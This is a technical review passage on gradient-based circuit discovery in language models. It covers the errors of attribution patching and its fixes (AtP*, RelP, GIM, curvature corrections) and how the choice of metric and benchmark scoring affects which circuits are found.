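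A method may be unable to trace an internal target even when the target is relevant. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. The model refused, and refusal-related features were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which stand for what the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the researchers could not tell what in the request had activated the refusal-related features.

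## Which errors remain whichever metric is chosen?

Attribution patching can be inaccurate even with the logit difference, which adds no curvature. Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects in the model that completes Python documentation. That model has four attention layers and no MLPs, so the curvature must arise in attention or normalisation, between the patched edge and the logits.

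Syed and colleagues concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects because the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. However, a least-squares slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, and their $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. The true and estimated effects must therefore have almost the same standard deviation, so the low slope reflects scatter more than a uniform doubling.

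They also moved single edges gradually from their clean to their corrupted activation. For the edge with the largest estimate, the logit difference rose at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the clean end overstated the total rise. Two other outliers, both edges from the embeddings, had curves of the same shape.

### Attention weights that barely respond

An attention head gives each position a score $a_j$, the match between a query and that position's key. A softmax turns these scores into weights $s_j$ that sum to 1, and the head adds up what it reads at each position using these weights. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive how the output responds to one score. If $g_j$ is the slope of the metric with respect to the weight $s_j$, then

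$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If one position has nearly all the attention weight, every term in the gradient through the attention softmax contains a factor close to zero. The output softmax can saturate in the same way, but this saturation happens inside the model, so a metric that is linear in the logits does not prevent it.

Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.9975. Moving all the attention to the second position would lower the logit difference by 3. A patch that lowers the first score by 8 reduces its weight to 0.12 and lowers the logit difference by 2.63. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.06.

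Kramár and colleagues found many such false near-zero scores among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. They fix this by computing the attention weights exactly after each patch to a query or key, then multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, this gives the correct fall of 2.63. Doing this for all queries and keys requires less extra compute than two forward passes.

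Their experiments use the negative log-probability, and they note that the logit difference might favour attribution patching. But the fix keeps the same metric and changes only the attention step, so that step caused attribution patching to miss the components the fix recovers.

The gradient in the formula also vanishes when all the positions with substantial weight affect the metric equally, because then $g_j - g_k = 0$. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0. The first two hold the same information, and the logit difference equals their combined attention weight. Lowering either score to 0 reduces the logit difference by only 0.009, because the attention shifts to the other position. Lowering both reduces it by 0.324. The small gradient correctly reflects the effect of changing one score, but it does not indicate the effect of changing both.

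### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If these effects have opposite signs, a modest error in either can reduce the estimated total effect to zero. For example, a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4 give a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is 0.

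Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero and recomputing all the scores. They repeat this for every layer and average the absolute scores. A component whose indirect effect runs mainly through one layer gets a large score when that layer's gradient is zeroed. This procedure, called GradDrop, needs an extra backward pass for each layer. GradDrop and the attention repair together make up AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching.

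GradDrop raised the scores of three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so an error in the indirect effect of less than a quarter for the first, or less than a tenth for the second, would be enough to hide the neuron. The third had no direct effect, so it needs another explanation, such as cancellation between two indirect routes.

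Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts. GradDrop also averages absolute values, so it discards the sign that would distinguish a negative component from a helpful one.

### Changing the rules of backpropagation

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. In the backward pass, they treat several quantities as constants:

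- the attention weights, so that each head becomes a linear function of what it reads
- the divisor in each normalisation layer
- the factor $\Phi(x)$ in the activation function GELU, which is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1

For gates, which multiply two functions of the same input, they assign half of the credit to each.

RelP's GELU rule helps because GELU has a minimum near $x = -0.75$, where its gradient is almost zero. If a patch moves a neuron's input from −0.75 to 2, the output rises by 2.12, but the gradient predicts a rise of about 0.002. RelP uses $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$ as the slope and predicts 0.62, which is still far too small because the rule is exact only for a patch that sets the input to zero.

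Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the names swapped, using the logit difference as the metric. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Since the metric is linear in the logits, attribution patching's error here comes entirely from the network. RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching, but because it holds the attention weights fixed, it gives no credit to a component that acts only by changing where a later head attends.

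Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, keeps the gradient through the attention weights but computes it differently. To approximate the effect of changing several scores at once, it recomputes each attention softmax in the backward pass with the scores divided by 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. In the example with scores of 4, 4 and 0, this raises the third position's weight from 0.009 to 0.063 and at least triples the gradient of the first two scores. GIM also treats the normalisation divisor as constant.

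GIM's last change applies to products. Attention scores multiply a query by a key, and both depend on the same residual stream. Edin and colleagues give an example with one number $X = 3$, a query of $4X$ and a key of $5X$, whose product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it includes the effect of $X$ twice, once through the query and once through the key. GIM therefore halves the gradient.

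Halving the gradient is right for removing $X$ completely but wrong for a small change. If $X$ falls from 3 to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, while the ordinary gradient predicts 36 and the halved one 18. One component usually supplies only part of the residual stream, so patching it may be closer to a small change. Edin and colleagues accept that the rule is too coarse for a component that contributes more to the query than to the key, but keeping the rule generally gave better results in their tests on input words.

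### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang leave backpropagation alone and add the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate. The remainder $\rho$ then has the bound

$$|\rho| \le \tfrac16 L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3,$$

where $L_3$ limits how fast the second derivatives in $H$ change along the patch. For a large patch, the remainder may still be too big, so they also divide the patch into $K$ steps and correct each one separately. The bound on the remainder then shrinks by a factor of $K^2$.

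They also use the correction as a warning. Their reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|},$$

is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It was not very selective, since it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

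The table shows the error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 34.07 |
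| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 41.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 77.68 |

The correction works very well on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual completion, most of the error remains even with five steps.

In GPT-2 small, such an error lowers the rank of head 4.11, which belongs to the known IOI circuit. The head's true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would miss it. Its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold. A one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The correction hardly changes the agreement between estimated and true rankings over all 144 heads, so it mainly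 helps a few heads near the cut-off.

Computing time limits how many components one can correct this way. Zhang and colleagues timed the alternatives on single neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons with second derivatives took about 19 seconds per layer, whereas exact patching took 1.3 to 2.6 seconds and gave slightly lower errors. If each component needs its own correction, it is faster to patch the component and measure the effect.

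### Whose curvature is it?

Zhang and Wang concluded that most of the error arises in later layers. To support this, they compared the curvature of the metric through the whole network with the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function. The network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger in three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

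Another of their results complicates this conclusion. The median error was 35.2% for neurons scored before their activation function and 4.3% for neurons scored after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. The true effect of patching a neuron is the same at either point, so the neuron's own activation function seems to cause much of the error after all. Its second derivative at the starting point is a poor guide to its curvature over a large patch. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the activation function, which requires no extra computation.

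Zhang and Wang's main experiments use the log-probability, so the curvature they measure also includes the metric's own, not just the network's. Their comparison of metrics in the last layer of Pythia-410M partly separates the two. The single logit adds no curvature, yet its error was about four fifths of the log-probability's. Most of the error on these neurons therefore comes from the network. The metric accounts for perhaps a fifth, though even that share is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. After the second-order correction, the error was 9.4% for the single logit and 15.4% for the log-probability.

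This test covers only one layer of one model, and few operations lie between that layer and the output. It does not show how much of the 18.07% error on the GPT-2 heads comes from the log-probability. Repeating the head experiments with the logit difference would show this, because any remaining curvature would come from the network.

### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

GIM's estimates for the top five heads were less accurate than plain attribution patching's on 12 of the 13 model-task combinations that Zhang and Wang compared. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M that did not single out the most important components, GIM reduced attribution patching's error from 4.4% to 2.6% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 31.4% for neurons.

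GIM estimates the effect of changing several interacting components together, while Zhang and Wang measure the effect of changing one alone. GIM's poor results for single heads therefore do not mean that it fails at its purpose. The joint effect matters more in circuit evaluation because everything outside the circuit is corrupted at once.

Knowing every single-edge effect exactly is not enough to find the best circuit by one of the scores in the circuit benchmark from Mueller and colleagues. That score is the area under the faithfulness curve as a circuit grows, where faithfulness uses the logit difference. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Edin and colleagues report 0.26 for EAP, 1.21 for exact patching of single edges and 2.02 for GIM. On multiple-choice questions in the same model, exact patching scores 0.85 and GIM 2.47. In GPT-2 small, exact patching is slightly ahead, at 2.30 against 2.24.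 GIM's advantage is limited to this score. On another, which ranks edges by absolute value, it did about as well as EAP-IG.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues noticed that errors on a single prompt often share a sign. Their method exactly patches a small sample of neurons whose estimates range from small to large, and takes the median error. It adds this median to the estimate for every neuron not yet patched, then uses the remaining budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The metric is the logit difference, so all the errors come from the network.

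In Gemma-2-9B, 256 of a layer's 14,336 neurons were patched, 64 of them as a sample for finding the median error. The average error was 17 to 26% lower than when the same time was spent patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the error on IOI.

The gain is small in absolute terms because plain attribution patching was already off by only 1.4 to 1.8% of the total effect size. Adding the same constant to every unmeasured estimate cannot change their signed order. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

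Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured some attention heads exactly on 50 prompts, averaged each head's error, and used that average to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical of the errors on other prompts. Where the correction helps, it saves computation overall only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

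### When other components compensate

Exact patching has no approximation error, but the effect it measures can be small because the rest of the model compensates. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head adds an extra 2.5 whenever the first is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. Switching to probability or KL divergence cannot recover the missing 2.5, because these metrics also depend only on the final output. If the compensation left all the logits unchanged, the measured effect would be zero on every output metric.

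Self-repair happens in the IOI circuit, where other heads take over when researchers remove the heads that copy the right name. Edin and colleagues list several other sources of self-repair. Some MLP neurons erase part of a head's contribution and have less to erase when the head is gone. Normalisation can also compensate by enlarging the remaining contributions, a mechanism that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identified.

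Edin and colleagues add another source of error, the attention softmax, which shifts weight to another position with the same information. They found cases of this in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. These counts are rough because they depend on thresholds the researchers chose for the purpose.

Researchers can hold the later components fixed to measure what a head contributes directly, or remove several components together. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added component, so nobody can test them all. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) instead learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. At each step, the method picks a random circuit size, softly corrupts the components that rank too low to fit, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. It averaged 5.6 on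 the circuit benchmark's hidden test set, while the runner-up averaged 1.95.

Reversing the patch can also reveal a redundant component. In the example with attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, lowering the first score reduced the logit difference by only 0.009. If the first two scores both start at 0, restoring the first to 4 raises the logit difference by 0.316.

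## Do different metrics lead to different circuits?

An error in a component's score changes the circuit only if it moves the component across the cut-off for inclusion. Two metrics can therefore score every component differently and still select the same circuit. Testing whether they do requires changing only the metric and comparing the resulting circuits.

### Early comparisons with known circuits

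*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* ran ACDC, a search that deletes edges one at a time, separately with KL divergence and with the metric that earlier researchers had used for each task. That metric was the logit difference for IOI and docstring completion, and the probability difference for greater-than. The paper did the same with two other methods. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and HISP ranks components by the absolute value of the gradient times the change in activation.

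The table shows how well the results matched circuits that researchers had found by hand, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of the known circuit's edges that a method recovers against the share of other edges it wrongly includes, as the threshold varies. A perfect match gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork Probing, KL | Subnetwork Probing, task metric | HISP, KL | HISP, task metric |
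|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

With ACDC, the metric made a large difference on two of the three tasks, and KL was better on both. With Subnetwork Probing, KL had a clear advantage only on IOI. The HISP figures for KL are hard to interpret because, by the paper's formula, every score should have been 0. The formula takes the gradient on the clean run, where the KL gradient is zero.

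When ACDC uses the logit difference as its metric, it also deletes harmful edges, which partly explains its poor match on IOI. Some of the resulting circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the whole model.

The paper reports two attempted fixes. The first rewarded circuits for matching the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. With this change, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, and whenever it was above the model's value, the search removed helpful edges that it would otherwise have kept. The second fix deleted an edge only if removing it changed the logit difference little in either direction. This recovered the IOI circuit even less well than the original rule.

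The logit difference alone does not explain the poor result, though. HISP used the same metric on the same task and reached 0.836, close to ACDC's 0.869 with KL. HISP scores everything once on the intact model, whereas each deletion in ACDC affects all later ones.

Syed and colleagues found something similar with EAP, which also scores all edges at once. EAP with the task metrics had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL had the highest on the third. So a method can recover known circuits well without KL. But EAP and ACDC also differ in how they select edges, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the metric contributed.

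Both papers depend on the hand-found circuits being right. Researchers had found those circuits using the task metrics, which ought to favour the task metrics in the comparison, so ACDC's better results with KL are all the more notable. But a close match to a hand-found circuit doesn't guarantee that the circuit works, as these docstring results show:

| Docstring circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL from the full model |
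|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Found by hand | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC with KL, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC with KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the hand-found one. On average, both score the wrong answer higher than the right answer, while the two larger circuits score the right answer higher. The circuits differ so much in size that this comparison doesn't show which metric selects better edges.

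### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the known IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0, so they judged circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap.

For six tasks, they scored every edge in GPT-2 small with EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching, using each task's own metric. They also ran EAP-IG and exact patching with KL divergence as the metric. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from each set of scores, and up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. A greedy search started at the logits and repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit. They wanted a circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of its edges.

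All the circuits were judged by the task metric, whichever metric had selected them.

| Task | Example and expected answer | Task metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to": "Mary" | Logit difference | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; exact patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that": "she" | Logit difference | EAP and EAP-IG trail exact patching up to 500 edges, but pass 0.8 |
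| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17": 42 or more | Probability difference | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–Country | "Tirana, the capital of": "Albania" | Logit difference | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": "are" | Probability difference | EAP circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
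| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other": "gems" | Probability difference | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL is fully faithful and EAP only halfway there |

EAP fails on subject–verb agreement largely because it ranks one edge too low, the one from the input embeddings to the first MLP. Without that edge, many of the heads EAP selects have no path from the input. Hanna and colleagues removed such heads before testing, and when the EAP circuit was limited to 100 or 200 edges, nothing was left.

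### Averaging gradients or changing the metric

Switching from EAP to EAP-IG with KL changes both the metric and the points where the method takes gradients. EAP cannot use KL on the clean run, so there is no EAP circuit found with KL to compare against. The experiment does include EAP-IG with the task metric, which changes only the gradient points.

On greater-than and Capital–Country, the whole gain in the table comes from switching from EAP to EAP-IG with the same metric. The switch also fixes the failure on subject–verb agreement, because EAP-IG gives the missing edge a high score with either metric. On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with the task metric already did much better than EAP, so at least part of the gap there comes from averaging too.

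The average can be rough. Three points were enough on the tasks where Hanna and colleagues varied the number. They also averaged just the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat this simpler method only on subject–verb agreement.

EAP-IG works better than EAP because it is better at identifying the top 50 or so edges. A mistake about one of these can ruin a circuit, while mistakes about the thousands of edges near the bottom hardly matter. EAP-IG does not estimate every edge more accurately. Its scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on every task, always higher than EAP's, but EAP's ranking of all edges agreed better with the exact ranking.

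On IOI, Hanna and colleagues note a large gap between exact patching and the gradient methods with the logit difference but not with KL. Changing the metric alone must therefore have made some of the circuits noticeably more or less faithful. The low plateau of EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference must come from the gradient estimates rather than the metric, because exact patching did much better with the same metric.

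On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL did better than exact patching with either metric, even though exact patching has no estimation error. Hanna and colleagues treat this result with caution because the KL circuit may perform so well by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

They repeated the gradient-based comparisons in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task. EAP-IG beat EAP wherever the circuits differed noticeably. They don't compare KL with the task metrics in their summary of these runs.

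### Selecting and judging by the same metric

A circuit has an advantage when it is evaluated with the same metric that was used to select it. In the earlier example, the model chooses between "Mary", "John" and "the". One component adds 4 to the logits of both names, and another adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" only. Suppose the circuit can contain only one of these components.

Corrupting the name component causes a KL divergence of 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the "Mary" component, so a one-component circuit chosen by KL divergence contains the name component. A circuit chosen by the logit difference between the names contains the "Mary" component, because no other component affects that difference. The table gives the share of the full model's behaviour that each circuit recovers.

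| Circuit | Selected by | Recovered logit difference | Recovered KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name component | KL | 0% | 80% |
| "Mary" component | Logit difference | 100% | 69% |

Each circuit wins under the metric that selected it.

A circuit can also score better when it is selected with the same kind of corruption used to test it. Mueller and colleagues test circuits by replacing the activations outside them with activations from a corrupted prompt. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP circuits selected with this kind of replacement had an error of 0.03 on one of the benchmark's scores, while those selected with average activations had an error of 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the first set-up is closer to the one used for evaluation.

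This advantage cannot explain why KL succeeded on Hypernymy, where circuits were evaluated by the probability difference. It could explain part of the lead of exact patching with the logit difference on IOI, where the same metric was used to select and evaluate the circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* selected circuits by KL on a task of continuing repeated text, and found that the methods' relative performance was much the same whether it evaluated the circuits by KL or by the loss.

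### A perfect score with parts missing

Even a well-chosen metric can give an incomplete circuit a perfect faithfulness score. Suppose four components contribute +4, +2, +1 and −3 to the logit difference, which is 0 when all four are corrupted. The full model then has a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only the first component also has a logit difference of 4, so its faithfulness is 1, even though it omits the suppressing component and two helpful ones.

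KL divergence would not necessarily reveal the missing part. If only two answers are possible, the logit difference determines both probabilities, so the divergence is also 0. Corrupting the suppressing component would reveal the omission, because it raises the full model's logit difference to 7 while the circuit's stays at 4.

Wang and colleagues used tests of this kind to check whether their IOI circuit was complete, comparing the circuit with the model after removing various components from both. Hanna and colleagues consider such tests resource-intensive and find it unclear how to choose sensibly what to remove. They tried to get complete circuits by selecting edges by absolute score, but could not prove that the circuits were complete.

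KL divergence does detect errors that cancel when logit differences are averaged across prompts. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 on two prompts, and a circuit has 6 on one and 2 on the other. The averages are equal, so a faithfulness ratio computed from them is 1. With two possible answers, the KL divergence is 0.02 on the first prompt and 0.07 on the second. These cannot cancel, because KL divergence is never negative.

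### How the benchmark scores circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, judges every circuit by the logit difference, whatever metric selected it. They acknowledge that no choice of metric is perfect and follow Zhang and Nanda's recommendation. Instead of testing a single circuit, they test ten from each method, containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. They plot faithfulness $f$ against the proportion $k$ of edges included, and compute two scores from the curve:

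$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit performs the task, with higher values being better, while the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit is from matching the model, with 0 being best. When a method finds whole components instead of edges, all of each component's outgoing edges count toward the circuit's size, so these circuits look large and usually score poorly.

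With the four components above, the scores depend on the order in which the components enter the circuit:

| Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed effect: +4, +2, +1, −3 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1 | 1.19 | 0.44 |
| Absolute effect: +4, −3, +2, +1 | 1, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Suppressor delayed: +4, +1, −3, +2 | 1, 1.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The signed order has the best CPR. The absolute order, which ranks the suppressing component early, has a better CMD than the signed order, as Mueller and colleagues intend. But the last order has an even better CMD, although it ranks the weakest component ahead of the suppressing one.

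Edin and colleagues object to CMD because a method that correctly gives a negative component a large absolute score will include it early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. They report CMD only in an appendix, for transparency.

The integrals also give little weight to small circuits. Hanna and colleagues were aiming for circuits with up to 2% of the edges, which cover only 2% of the range of $k$. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.6 up to 3% of the edges and 1 beyond that, its CMD would be only about 0.01. Two metrics could therefore select quite different small circuits and get almost the same CMD.

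The published CMD scores include these:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of single edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Uniform Gradient Sampling learns which edges to keep by training a mask. Methods of this kind usually train the mask to minimise KL divergence from the full model. Uniform Gradient Sampling nearly ties with EAP-IG on IOI, so training for overall similarity doesn't necessarily give a poor match on the logit difference. It does worse on multiple choice, but the metric may not be the reason, because the method also selects edges differently. Exact patching's poor results in Qwen may come partly from using fewer examples, since it takes so long to run.

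### Discovery methods in 2026

Recent work still usually uses logit-based metrics, but researchers have not settled on one. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the logit difference, attribution graphs usually start from mean-subtracted logits, and Zhang and Wang mostly used the log-probability. EAP-IG, the default method in the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, works with any differentiable metric, so users still have to choose one.

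Other papers have adopted the benchmark's scores for evaluation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition between circuit discovery methods, uses CPR and CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to evaluate RelP on Llama 3.1. Both scores are based on the logit difference, so a CMD of 0 means that the circuit and the model favor the correct answer equally strongly, though their probabilities for other tokens may still differ.

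A recent comparison in *Beyond Patching* changes only the metric. The paper runs EAP-IG with the task metric and with KL, as baselines for its own method, on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It ranks the attention heads, corrupts the top $K$, and measures how much of the task metric is left. A good ranking makes the metric fall quickly.

EAP-IG with KL has an advantage when researchers also judge the circuits by KL. The paper's test instead uses the logit or probability difference, so any such advantage goes to the task-metric version. The two versions still performed similarly on several tasks. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, including Gendered Pronoun, corrupting roughly 5 to 15 of the 144 heads removed about 80% of the effect with either version.

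The paper also measured how highly each method ranked the 26 heads in the known IOI circuit, using average precision, which is 1 if all 26 come first and about 0.18 for a random order. EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL all scored between 0.86 and 0.89. So on this task, switching the metric hardly affected how well EAP-IG recovered the known heads, although the two rankings could still differ in their order or in the other heads they included.

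In Pythia-160M, the scores on the two greater-than tasks were unusable. The normalised score should have stayed between 0 and 1, but it rose above 1.5 and fell below −0.5, even for random rankings. *Beyond Patching* attributes this to the small difference between the clean metric and its value with all heads corrupted. If that difference is 0.02, a fluctuation of 0.01 in the metric changes the normalised score by 0.5. A metric that barely registers the behaviour in the model under study can therefore make a comparison of circuits meaningless.

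The largest model in these comparisons, which vary only the metric, is still Pythia-2.8B, which Hanna and colleagues tested in 2024. Studies of larger models have varied other parts of the procedure. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they built a circuit from the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples, then kept the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

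The results give a sense of how much circuits vary for reasons other than the metric. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit:

| Circuits compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 |

Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Much of the overlap between different tasks' circuits comes from MLP blocks that EAP-IG selects for nearly every task. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' circuits did.

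Circuits made of single neurons behaved differently from those made of whole components. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more than removing other tasks' neurons did. But the neurons shared by at least half of the examples typically made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for whole components. So even with the same metric, neuron-level circuits found on different examples may have little in common. Researchers who compare metrics on different examples could mistake this variation for an effect of the metric.

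Li and Subramani judged the circuits by accuracy after setting the removed components to zero. On IOI, removing the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged, though it may still have weakened the model's preference for the right name.
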